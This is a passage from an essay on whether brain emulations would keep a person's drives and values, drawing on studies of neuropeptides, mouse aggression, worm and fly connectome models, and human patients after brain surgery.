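Milk release is a reflex rather than a motive, so the example shows only that chemical spread can organise activity in the hypothalamus. Taste aversion is closer to a value. An animal that feels sick some hours after eating a new food will avoid it afterwards, so it has stopped wanting something it might otherwise have liked. To learn this, its brain has to keep some trace of the taste until the nausea starts. In 2015 work that Byrnes describes, Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely trace in the insular cortex, a region that handles taste. A new taste set off two chemical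 changes inside neurons there. Both began 15 to 30 minutes later. One faded after about three hours and the other after about eight.

An emulation without those changes would keep its source's old aversions but could not acquire new ones in the same way. The people building the model might also mistake the effects of those changes for noise. If they recorded a neuron assuming that only the last few seconds affected it, the same input would seem to produce different results on different days.

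Byrnes's third example is the metabotropic receptor, which starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell when a neurotransmitter binds to it. These reactions can have many effects, such as changing which channels open, altering the learning rules of the cell's synapses, switching genes on or off, or making the cell produce more of some neuropeptide. The effects can last for seconds or for days. An ionotropic receptor is easier to model because it is itself a channel, and binding simply opens it and lets charged particles into the cell, with a fast, local effect. All known dopamine receptors are metabotropic, as are nearly all serotonin receptors and the receptors for oxytocin and the closely related neuropeptide vasopressin. So the chemicals that neuroscientists most often associate with wanting, mood and attachment act mainly through the receptors that are hardest to model. davidad's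 scan would record how many of these receptors each cell has, but builders would still have to learn from living tissue what each one triggers.

Byrnes also mentions evidence that neurons store some information in the cell nucleus by changing which genes are active. He thinks people often exaggerate how much this matters for human learning, but he doesn't think it can be ignored. Glial cells in the brain's daily clock, which is also in the hypothalamus, switch genes on and off over about 24 hours and influence when an animal moves about.

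More broadly, he worries that builders won't know which of these details matter until their model behaves correctly. He quotes a history of neuroscience, which he warns he hasn't checked, on the thirty-odd neurons that drive rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. Researchers have long known the complete wiring and have studied the cells for decades, but still can't fully explain how the rhythms arise. They at least know what rhythm they are looking for, whereas nobody could specify in advance the exact pattern of activity that should accompany Anna's affection for her son.

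### How a mouse stays angry

The best evidence on how a drive persists comes from David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. A male mouse that meets a rival sniffs, lunges, breaks off and attacks again. He stays ready to fight for minutes, so something in his brain must maintain the aggressive state through the pauses.

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, found a candidate in the ventromedial hypothalamus. They recorded many neurons at once and treated their combined activity as a single point moving through an abstract space. The point behaved as if it were in a long valley with a nearly level floor. If pushed up the side, it soon rolled back down, but if pushed along the floor, it stayed near its new position and drifted back only slowly. Mathematicians call this a *line attractor*.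 The further activity had moved along the line, the more intense the aggression. A position on the line can therefore act as a running total of recent provocations that slowly fades.

Neurons elsewhere might have produced the pattern and passed it on. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested this in mice that were held still while they watched other mice fight, which engages many of the same cells as fighting. The researchers identified the neurons that contributed most to movement along the line. They then removed the other mice and used laser light to reactivate five of those neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Across eight mice, activity along the line rose with each of the first three pulses before levelling off, and didn't return to its starting level between them. Stimulating five neurons that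 contributed to a faster pattern made activity jump and then fall straight back. So the hypothalamus was adding up the pulses and holding the total locally.

The team then asked what could make the total last. Most theories of line attractors rely on feedback through fast synapses, in which neurons keep re-exciting one another. In a simple network of this kind, the time for which activity persists is

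**persistence = duration of one signal ÷ (1 − feedback strength)**

where a feedback strength of 1 would mean that each round of activity exactly replaced itself. A fast synapse acts for about 0.1 seconds. To make activity persist for 100 seconds, well within the range of 50 to 200 that the team measured, the feedback strength would have to be 0.999. If it were just 0.1% too weak, persistence would drop to about 50 seconds, and if it were 0.2% too strong, activity would grow without limit. If each signal instead lasts 20 seconds, as the effects of a neuropeptide might, a feedback strength of only 0.8 is enough, and a 1% error shortens persistence by only about four seconds.

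Vinograd and colleagues used a more realistic model and reached the same conclusion. At the connection density the team had measured, networks with fast synapses could not hold the state for long enough, while networks with signals lasting about 20 seconds could. If slow chemistry sustains a drive, an emulation that includes the chemistry may tolerate moderate errors in its wiring map. But a team that left the chemistry out and tried to compensate by adjusting the synapses would need far more precision than any current scan provides.

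Wiring still mattered. The mice were inbred and almost genetically identical, but the aggressive state lasted longer in some than in others. The strength of the connections among the relevant neurons accounted for 87% of that variation, though this figure comes from only eight animals and could easily be too high. The earlier study had found that mice in which the state lasted longer were also more aggressive. So some mice may be more aggressive than others partly because of the strength of these connections, which experience may be able to alter.

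### Removing two receptors

The most direct test of whether chemistry carries the drive comes from *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used gene editing to disable the receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin in the ventromedial hypothalamus of adult male mice. The mice had grown up with working receptors, so their brains had developed normally. Control mice received the same editing enzyme with a scrambled guide RNA.

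*The neural computation of internal affective states* (Nair, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports 11 mice in each group. When another male entered the cage, the edited mice attacked less often, took longer to start, and stopped sooner. They sniffed the intruder as much as the controls did and moved at the same speed during attacks. Their behaviour towards females did not change measurably. The editing had weakened the drive to attack and left related drives largely unchanged.

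The team edited a separate set of mice on only one side of the brain and recorded neurons on that side. The unedited side compensated, so these mice fought normally, and reduced fighting could not explain any difference in the recordings. In seven edited mice, 34.6% of the recorded neurons responded to a male intruder, compared with 38.3% in a smaller control group. A computer program could still use the activity to tell whether the intruder was male or female with almost perfect accuracy. Some finer tuning was lost, as the share of neurons that responded only to males fell from 14.4% to 6.3%. But the largest change was in how long activity lasted, because the line attractor had disappeared.

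In Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain*, Mountoufaris says the edited animals could not "sustain the anger state required to escalate the aggression". They still recognised a rival and could attack him, but the effect of provocation no longer built up. An emulation built from a perfect map of a normal mouse's wiring, but without these two receptors, might well behave the same way. It would also pass a careless inspection, because its neurons would be about as active as the original's and would respond to the right things.

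No single animal in the experiment showed both the missing attractor and the reduced fighting, so the link between them is an inference, though a natural one. The team disabled both receptors together, so we can't tell which one matters more. The edited mice still fought, so something else must also support aggression. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), a review by the same laboratory, treats how cells and circuits produce these states as an open question. The chemistry may matter in people too, since drugs that block a vasopressin receptor have reduced aggression, according to the 2026 review *Vasopressin 1a Receptor Antagonists for Pathological Aggression*.

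Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and biologists long credited oxytocin with the bond. The Scientist's *Monogamous Rodents Don’t Need “Love Molecule” To Pair Up* reports that a team led by Devanand Manoli disabled the oxytocin receptor gene in vole embryos, and the adults still paired. One explanation is that other signals do the same job. Another is that a brain that grows up without the receptor develops some other way to form the bond. If the second is right, the finding gives little reassurance about leaving the receptors out of an emulation, because Anna's brain grew up with them and came to depend on them, and her copy would lose them all at once.

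### The same brain on a different day

Hormones can switch a drive on and off without much change in the neurons' overall activity. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) found a similar valley in the hypothalamus of female mice, where movement along it seems to track sexual arousal. The valley was present when the females were in the receptive phase of their cycle and absent a few days later, though overall activity was about the same. Two scans of one mouse, taken days apart, could therefore produce emulations with different drives. Unless the emulations also modeled the hormonal cycle, each would keep the drives the mouse had on the day of the scan.

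A complete wiring map may reveal little about such states. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* (2025) reports that switching on certain neurons in female fruit flies produced a readiness to fight that lasted for minutes. Recordings showed that the neurons' own activity stopped as soon as the stimulation did, even though the connectome shows that they strongly excite one another, which could have kept them active. The state must be held somewhere else, and the researchers don't yet know where.

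In a study of hunger, *Feeding state-dependent neuropeptidergic modulation of reciprocally interconnected inhibitory neurons biases sensorimotor decisions* (2025), electron microscope images of a fly circuit showed the small packets in which neurons store neuropeptides. This suggested that the cells release a hunger signal, but the images could not show which neighbours would respond to it. Other methods showed that only one type of neuron in the circuit had the receptor. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode* reports that even in the worm, which has 302 neurons, neuropeptides help to determine how long an animal keeps fleeing after an electric shock, while dopamine and serotonin seem to matter little.

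### Is memory a good guide?

Most optimism about scanning concerns memory. Most neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues thought long-term memory is stored mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, but they were much less confident that anyone could read it from there. Only 45.6% agreed that a static snapshot of a whole brain, even one that recorded the state of individual biomolecules, could in theory yield even a single specific memory, such as a route through a maze, and 32.1% disagreed. Asked what else someone might need to read the memory, 46.5% chose recordings of changing activity and 15.2% chose measurements of chemical and electrical gradients.

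The respondents also seemed to fall into two camps. Their estimates of the chance that a well-preserved brain would retain at least some readable memories clustered around 75% and around 10%, so few of them gave an answer near the median of 41%. Their median estimate of the chance of a successful emulation was about 40%, but it rose to 62% if builders had recorded from the individual before preserving its brain.

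None of these questions was about motivation, which probably depends on different physical materials from memory. A memory has to outlast the activity that created it, so the brain must store it in something durable. But drives have to rise and fall with circumstances; hunger, for example, should fade after a meal.

Losing Anna's passing moods would matter little. If the scan erases the hunger or annoyance she felt that morning, her copy has lost no more than she loses in a night's sleep. Her lasting temperament is probably durable in the way memory is, as the surgical patients who wake with their personalities intact suggest. The risk is that the emulation might not correctly rebuild the mechanisms that turn temperament into moods and urges from one minute to the next.

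Errors in motivation could also be broader and harder to notice than errors in memory. A scan that garbles the synapses storing the name of Anna's first school would make the copy get that one fact wrong. But if the model makes every dopamine receptor slightly too weak, the error affects everything the copy might want, possibly without making any of its answers obviously false.

### Mandelbaum's doubts

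The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum draws a more radical conclusion in *Everything and More* (2022). He points out that copying a brain without understanding it saves effort only if the parts to be copied are fairly coarse, and he doubts that they are. A connectome leaves out steroid hormones from elsewhere in the body, as well as neuromodulators that can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm. In the worm, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse.

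Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities. The properties that make up a mind may lie below the level of the neuron. Emulation would then still be possible in principle, but each finer level of detail multiplies the data required, and copying the brain molecule for molecule would be far out of reach. Alternatively, conscious feeling may depend on the brain's particular biology, so that no software could have it. He doesn't claim that this biological theory is true, only that nobody has ruled it out.

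If it is true, he argues, an emulation that felt nothing might also want nothing, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. On many philosophical theories it could not have beliefs either, because a state must combine with desires to produce action in order to count as a belief. "Cognition without conation is just a spinning wheel connected to nothing," he writes, where "conation" means wanting and striving.

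Mandelbaum's first possibility is less damaging than he suggests. Few serious plans for emulation rely on a connectome alone, and a model can include more than a wiring map without copying every molecule. Vinograd and colleagues reproduced a lasting aggressive state in a model whose main chemical detail was a single number, the 20 seconds for which each signal acts. An emulation may therefore need only a fairly coarse description of the brain, once researchers know which few chemical facts to add. Vinograd's team knew what to add because they had already watched the state persist in living mice, which illustrates Byrnes's point that researchers need to understand the brain first.

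The biological theory is harder to answer, but its step from feeling to motivation is questionable. People often act on motives they don't notice. An emulation that reproduced the causes of Anna's behaviour might go to her son's concert whether or not it felt anything. Someone who thinks love has to be felt would say that the copy had lost her values even though it still made her choices. An emulation with no motivation would be a harmless failure, because it would sit idle and everyone would notice. The failure would be far harder to recognise if the emulation had most of Anna's drives at slightly wrong strengths.

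### What a scan would have to record

| Neural detail | What it plausibly contributes to motivation | Do current scans capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Ties particular people, places and foods to drives; helps to sustain states such as aggression | Yes, for whole fly brains and small pieces of human brain, with some tracing errors |
| Strength of each synapse | Learned likes, dislikes and attachments; probably some differences in temperament | Partly. Size is visible, but modellers have to infer strength from it |
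| Densities of receptors and ion channels | Whether a chemical such as dopamine excites or quietens a cell, and by how much | Electron microscopes mostly miss them; expansion microscopy shows only the proteins that researchers label |
| Neuropeptides and their receptors | Keep a state going between provocations | Barely. Storage packets are visible, but not which cells will respond |
| Spread of chemicals outside synapses | Coordinates cells that have no wired connection | No. A model would have to calculate it |
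| Chemical cascades inside cells | Link events hours apart, as in taste aversion; alter how synapses learn | Mostly no. Fixing the tissue may preserve many of the molecules, but labels reveal few of them |
| Gene activity in neurons and glia | Daily rhythms and long-lasting changes in how a cell responds | Not across a whole brain |
| Hormones from the body | Switch some drives on and off over days | No. A blood test could give levels at one moment, but not the cycle |
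| Update rules | How wants change with experience | No. Researchers have to learn them from living tissue |

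## What have emulated animal brains shown about behaviour and drives?

Disabling two receptors stopped mice from staying angry. Models of whole animal brains leave out far more than two receptors, so they are the closest we have to a direct test of what an emulation can do without. None is a finished emulation. Schons argues that an emulation would need at least a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and chemical systems such as hormones, realistic neural activity, and connections that change with use. No existing model has all four.

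Simple needs such as hunger are the place to look for something like a value in a worm or a fly. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. A fly that has just eaten is less likely to respond this way to the same sugar, because its internal state has changed. A model has something like a drive if its response to a stimulus depends on such a state, and if the state changes as the need is met. A model that gives the same response every time has only a reflex, even if its movements look lifelike.

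### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long, has needs that change with circumstances. It searches when food runs out and becomes inactive once it is full, and males sometimes leave food to look for a mate. It also learns which smells go with food. Researchers published most of its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through printed microscope images. Nobody has yet turned that diagram into a full emulation.

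Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, compare the worm to a computer chip. To simulate a chip, engineers need a list of its parts and connections, and a rule giving each part's output for any input. The worm's connectome supplies the list but not the rules. They quote an earlier warning that nobody could get "from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons" without knowing the strength and timing of the connections and the properties of the neurons.

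The rules are hard to measure even in a worm. Electrodes can record from only a few cells at a time, and researchers have to cut through the worm's outer layer and hold it still to use them. Microscopes can record many neurons at once, but a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, which makes the neurons hard to track. Schons reports that the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. Inferring the rules from behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because many different combinations of neuronal properties can produce the same movement.

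OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, tried to simulate a whole worm. Its contributors joined the worm's wiring diagram to a physical model of its body and muscles, and estimated the properties of many ion channels from those of other species. *OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview of the project, describes future simulations in which researchers could knock out any component. The model can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that its signals run only from the nervous system to the body, so nothing the simulated worm touches or smells can affect what it does. It cannot find food or learn, and it has nothing that could serve as hunger.

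### Signals that bypass the wires

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms in which every neuron carried one protein that light could switch on and another that glowed when the neuron was active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated a single neuron for half a second or less and recorded which others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

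The team then compared these responses with the predictions of a model based on the connectome. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more, but the overall match was poor. Many neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no response to each other, while some pairs with almost no predicted link responded strongly. Across all pairs, the model predicted the size of the response less well than assigning every pair the average value would have. The researchers next fitted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measurements. The match improved but was still poor. Better measurements of each synapse might therefore not be enough to make a model that has only synapses accurate.

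Some of the missing signals were chemical. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that largely blocks the release of neuropeptides, dopamine and similar chemicals outside synapses. In 53 pairs of neurons, signals passed in normal worms but not in the mutants. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it activated many others, including three types that the wiring model predicted would not respond.

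Some of these signals took effect in less than a second. At least for worms, that counts against davidad's argument that chemicals drifting through tissue are too slow to take part in quick reactions. But distances in a worm's head are tiny, and Randi and colleagues suggest the same signals may be slower or weaker in larger brains. Their worms were also immobilised, and the added genes made the strain much less active than ordinary worms.

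A neuron might respond to the same stimulation on one trial and not on the next, and sometimes its response changed from excitation to inhibition. The researchers think this reflects the worm's internal state and recent history, along with differences between worms. A model that uses only the average response would leave out the variation that a drive produces.

In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped where these chemical signals could go. They started from laboratory tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors, and kept 92 pairings that worked at low concentrations. They then looked up which neurons make each neuropeptide and which make its receptor. The map shows a possible connection from one neuron to another if the first makes the neuropeptide, the second makes its receptor, and both have fibres in the same bundle.

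This chemical network is far denser than the wired one. It contains about 34% of all possible connections between neurons, or 44% if signals can travel somewhat further, compared with 2.5% for synapses. That amounts to roughly 31,000 potential chemical connections and 2,300 wired ones. Only about one in twenty of the chemical connections runs between neurons that also share a synapse, so the wiring diagram is almost no help in locating the rest.

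The difference is especially large in the pharynx, the muscular organ a worm eats with. Its neurons have dense synaptic connections to one another but almost none to the rest of the nervous system. In the neuropeptide map, however, every type of pharyngeal neuron receives at least 90% of its incoming connections from outside the pharynx. A worm emulation built only from synapses would therefore have a feeding organ that the rest of the nervous system could barely influence. Across the animal kingdom, neuropeptides help control feeding, sleep, arousal and reproduction, the behaviours where one would most expect to find drives.

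The map shows which signals are possible, but not which ones worms use or how strong they are. Researchers would still have to find out what each one does. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* suggests two ways to do this. They could predict how molecules behave from their structure, as the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, or they could use light to disturb individual proteins in living cells and record the results.

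### A worm that follows food

BAAIWorm, which a team led by Lei Ma released in 2024, gives its simulated worm some of the senses that OpenWorm lacked. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a simulated body with 96 muscles, surrounded by a gradient of food. The food concentration at the worm's position affects its neurons, which drive the muscles and move the worm to a place with a different concentration. The simulated worm zigzags towards the food much as a real worm does.

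The centre describes a model of all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues say the working network has 136. Each of these has a realistic shape and up to 14 kinds of ion channel. The team checked five model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and based the properties of the others on similar cells. A computer then adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in living worms. Because the model relies so heavily on estimates and tuning, its success cannot show that the wiring diagram alone was enough.

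Removing some of its connections did disrupt its movement, which suggests the network contributes to the behaviour. But moving towards food isn't the same as being hungry. Neither description includes anything that would make the worm lose interest in food after eating. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes neuropeptides.

Other worm models have the same limitation. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, describes one that uses the complete connectome. It crawls forwards and backwards, and turns or backs away when the experimenter stimulates it at the right moments. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) focuses on the neurons that switch a worm between forward and reverse. Without a stimulus, the model network settles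 into a state that favours moving forwards, as real worms seem to do. This tendency lasts, but it is built in and does not respond to a need.

Another approach is to train a model to predict neural activity directly from recordings, without modelling the underlying biology. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model trained on 284 worms that can predict about 20 seconds ahead. They estimate that it would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to reach two minutes. Two minutes is barely long enough to cover a mouse's aggressive mood, and far too short to cover the hours between meals.

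### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The fruit fly has a much larger brain than the worm, and models based on its wiring have been more successful. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons built from the connectome of an adult female. The model uses the same simple rules for every neuron and ignores its shape and receptor types. Neurons differ only in their connections and in the neurotransmitter each is predicted to release, which determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.

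At the start of a run, every neuron is silent and has a voltage of −52 millivolts. The researchers make a chosen group of sensory neurons fire at a fixed rate. Each spike then adds an input to every neuron downstream:

**input from one spike = number of synapses × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory) × 0.275 millivolts**

The inputs push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down, and both the inputs and the voltage fade within milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 millivolts, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The team adjusted only the 0.275 and took all the other numbers from earlier experiments and models, or from the connectome.

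When the researchers activated sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread in every run to the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The model also made new predictions. Researchers had thought that one class of taste neuron, which responds to weak salt, attracted flies. In the model, activating these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. The team then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies that were tasting sugar. The flies became less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar but still extended it towards strong sugar, as predicted. The model also identified the main neurons in a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

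Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions and found that 91% were correct. Many of the predictions were easy, which makes this figure less impressive. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time to see which would make a fly extend its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95%. But only 14 types caused this response, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14. On the predictions outside this test, its accuracy was 84%.

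The model's errors suggest which missing details matter. Because every neuron starts out silent, the model cannot reproduce circuits in which one neuron works by quietening another that is normally active. It also failed to predict that living flies need a neuron called Usnea to start feeding on sugar. The researchers suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, so they disabled a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea neurons. The flies fed less, just as they did when those neurons were silenced entirely.

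Shiu and colleagues say their model leaves out internal state, and they expect it to perform badly where neuromodulators or signals outside synapses are important. In a real fly, hunger acts mainly on the neurons that taste sugar and on a few of the cells they connect to, while thirst adjusts the neurons that taste water. In the model, the experimenter decides how strongly those neurons fire. The model can therefore show what happens after hunger has set the strength of the sugar signal, but it contains no hunger. It would respond to the thousandth identical sugar signal as readily as to the first.

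### Putting the fly brain in a body

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, and eating. Eon said in its announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, that the emulated brain's own circuits drove these behaviours and that the brain model was 95% accurate, a figure that probably comes from the proboscis test. Nemitz (2026), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, repeated the claim that the fly was "a real copy", not an animation or a reinforcement learning agent.

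Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team, which included Shiu, combined several published models. The brain was Shiu's model of the fly brain, with a separate model of the visual system attached. The body was a detailed physical simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passed sensory information from the body to the brain model, calculated the response, and sent commands back to the body.

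A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry those commands from the brain down to the body. Eon uses only a handful, including two for steering, one for forward speed and one that triggers feeding. Separate programs, which researchers had trained to imitate the movements of real flies, turn the signals into steps. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The team also chose by hand how strongly each neuron would affect the body, and admits that these choices were somewhat arbitrary.

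Eon calls the emulated fly's visual system "decorative" because it contributes so little to behaviour. The company says hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, and that the demonstration does not prove a brain's structure is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

Some neuroscientists were much more critical. One called the video misleading, and another, who had trained in a laboratory that studies fly movement, said that almost everything Eon had done was already in the published research. They were mainly concerned that viewers would credit the brain model with behaviour that came from the trained programs.

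A later experiment showed how easily that can happen. Researchers linked the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so their wiring can hardly contain instructions for walking. All the learning took place in the added network, and the researchers said a randomly connected brain would have done just as well.

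The walking in Eon's video is therefore no evidence that the emulated brain works. The timing of the fly's turning, grooming and feeding is better evidence, because signals from the brain model trigger those actions. But Shiu's model, which had no body, had already shown how taste and touch trigger feeding and grooming. Eon could strengthen its case by running the same virtual fly with a shuffled connectome, as Shiu and colleagues did in their sugar experiments. Its account reports no such comparison.

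### Fish, mice and the behaviours that survive

Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons, and models of them also reproduce mainly reflexes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model, based partly on the fish's wiring, that accurately predicts the neural activity that holds the eyes in position. Other models include a simulated body and swim along with a moving background, as real larvae do. The models of mouse visual cortex contain no hypothalamus, so they cannot show whether an emulated mouse would get angry or stay angry.

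Across these animals, some reflex-like behaviour has survived a large loss of detail. Shiu's model has no neuromodulators and treats every neuron as identical, yet it correctly predicts much of what happens when a fly tastes sugar. This is encouraging for emulation, but the evidence comes from favourable cases. The team chose feeding because researchers already knew the circuit well and because the taste and motor neurons were both in the mapped part of the fly. The response also ends within moments, so slow chemistry has little time to matter.

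Needs and moods have hardly been tested, because the models leave out the parts that would produce them. Researchers could test hunger by giving a model fly a simulated gut and the chemical signals that indicate how full it is. The fly would pass if it stopped eating at about the point where a real fly would, then started again some hours later without anyone adjusting its neurons. If it passed, researchers could remove one kind of detail at a time to find out which ones hunger depended on.

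### A typical animal or a particular one?

A model fly that became hungry at the right times might still not be a copy of any particular fly. It would then be a species-typical emulation, level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, rather than an emulation of an individual, which is level 5. Almost all the animal results so far concern behaviour typical of the species.

Most worm models combine data from more than one worm. The 1986 wiring diagram draws on parts of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. Randi's atlas averages the responses of 113 worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, though researchers often treat worms as interchangeable. Nobody knows how much the differences in wiring affect behaviour. A composite model could behave like a normal worm without matching any individual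 worm.

Haspel and colleagues propose pooling data from a great many worms. They would stimulate the worms' neurons, work out a rule for how each type of neuron responds, and measure how much the rule varies between animals. Each simulation would then draw its settings from that range. Together the simulations should reproduce the variety found among real worms, which is a sensible goal for biology. Doing the same with human brains would produce a population of plausible people with a realistic mix of generosity and selfishness, but none of them would be a copy of a particular person.

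The fly model comes closer to copying an individual, since its wiring came from one female. But its other settings came from studies of other flies, and Shiu and colleagues tested its predictions on other flies too. That was the right way to learn how flies in general taste sugar. It also means every successful prediction was about something that female shared with the rest of her species.

Schons notes that flies have idiosyncratic "personalities", and Zanichelli and colleagues rate emulations on a scale from no personality traits to a complete profile. To test whether emulations preserve these individual differences, researchers could film several flies for days and record their habits, such as a tendency to turn left or to return quickly to food after a fright. They would then scan each fly's brain, build an emulation, and check whether it behaved more like its source than like the other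 flies. This would be an animal version of the corrected score for Anna, which gives no credit for matching the average person.

The test would be demanding because researchers would need a record of behaviour and a brain scan from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues say that datasets combining wiring with recorded neural activity from one individual are exceptionally rare. Researchers would also have to choose which habits to record before the scan, because it destroys the fly.

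## How much damage or chemical change do human values survive?

Injury, surgery, disease and medicine alter human brains every day, creating natural experiments in whether a person's values survive the change. Unlike flies, patients can answer questions about right and wrong, and most have relatives who remember how they behaved before. The main weakness of this evidence is that almost nobody measures people's values before a stroke or dementia, so researchers mostly have to compare patients with other people rather than with their earlier selves.

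### Half a brain

When a child has severe epilepsy that drugs can't control, surgeons sometimes remove one of the brain's two hemispheres, or cut all its connections to the other. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six adults who had this operation between the ages of three months and eleven years. Their verbal comprehension scores ranged from 91 to 118 and averaged 105.5, compared with a population average of 100. They did worse on visual and spatial reasoning, averaging about 85, and roughly five in six people would score higher than that.

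The scans tracked resting activity in 200 patches of the surviving hemisphere. In most people, these patches form seven networks, and activity rises and falls together within each one. The six patients had the same seven networks, with normal links inside each one but unusually strong links between them. In four of the six, the links between networks were stronger than in 95% of a comparison group of 1,482 people. The researchers suggest that these stronger links may help a single hemisphere support normal thought. The patterns were also distinctive enough that, for five of the six, a computer could match a person's second scan to their first from among more than a thousand people, although both scans came from the same session.

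This is encouraging for anyone who worries about how much detail an emulation will lose. But these patients lost a hemisphere before they had grown up, and most of their adult values formed afterwards in the half that remained. Their cases show that a capable person can develop with half a brain, but not that an adult's values would survive losing a hemisphere, as would happen if builders copied only one of Anna's.

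*Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a closer case, a middle-aged man whose surgeons disconnected almost all of one hemisphere after a massive stroke. Six years later he was functioning well, and his remaining hemisphere had the same strengthened links between networks. So at least one man could still compensate as an adult, though he had six years to adapt. A copy of Anna with a hemisphere missing would start out like a patient the morning after the operation, and if it were a frozen emulation, without the rules for learning, it would stay that way.

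### Stopping the brain and restarting it

*Structural brain preservation* cites some operations on the aorta, the body's main artery, as evidence that memory and personality survive a pause in the brain's electrical activity. In these operations, surgeons have to stop the patient's circulation, so they first cool the patient, often to 20 °C or below, to reduce the brain's need for oxygen. The paper also cites avalanche victims who recovered after cold had stopped their hearts.

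Cooling does not stop the brain's electrical activity as completely as this argument suggests. According to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*, between 75% and 88% of patients still have some detectable activity at 20 °C, and activity disappears in more than 95% of patients only at about 12.7 °C. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) monitored 36 patients cooled to an average of 19.7 °C and obtained usable recordings from nine. Six showed no brain waves while their circulation was stopped. The other three had slow waves of a kind that also occurs in sleep. The electrodes were only on the forehead, so they could have missed activity elsewhere in the brain, even in the six patients who showed no waves.

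Patients seem to recover well after surgeons stop their circulation under deep cooling. In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues sent questionnaires to 45 such patients with mentally demanding jobs. The 29 who replied had spent between 17 and 54 minutes without circulation. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change" since before the operation, they rated themselves 3.01 on average, and their relatives, usually spouses, rated them 3.00. Patients whose aortic surgery did not require deep cooling gave nearly identical answers. The 16 who didn't reply may have been doing worse.

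Results on formal tests are slightly worse. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarises a comparison of 29 deeply cooled patients with 33 others. After surgery, 11 of the cooled patients and 13 of the others had some cognitive deficit, nearly two in five of each group, so the operation itself seems to cause some impairment and the deep cooling to add little. *Neurologic Recovery after Prolonged Circulatory Arrest in Surgery for Aortic Dissection* reports an extreme case, in which a woman spent a total of 91 minutes without circulation. Four months later, tests found no general decline and only a moderate problem with attention.

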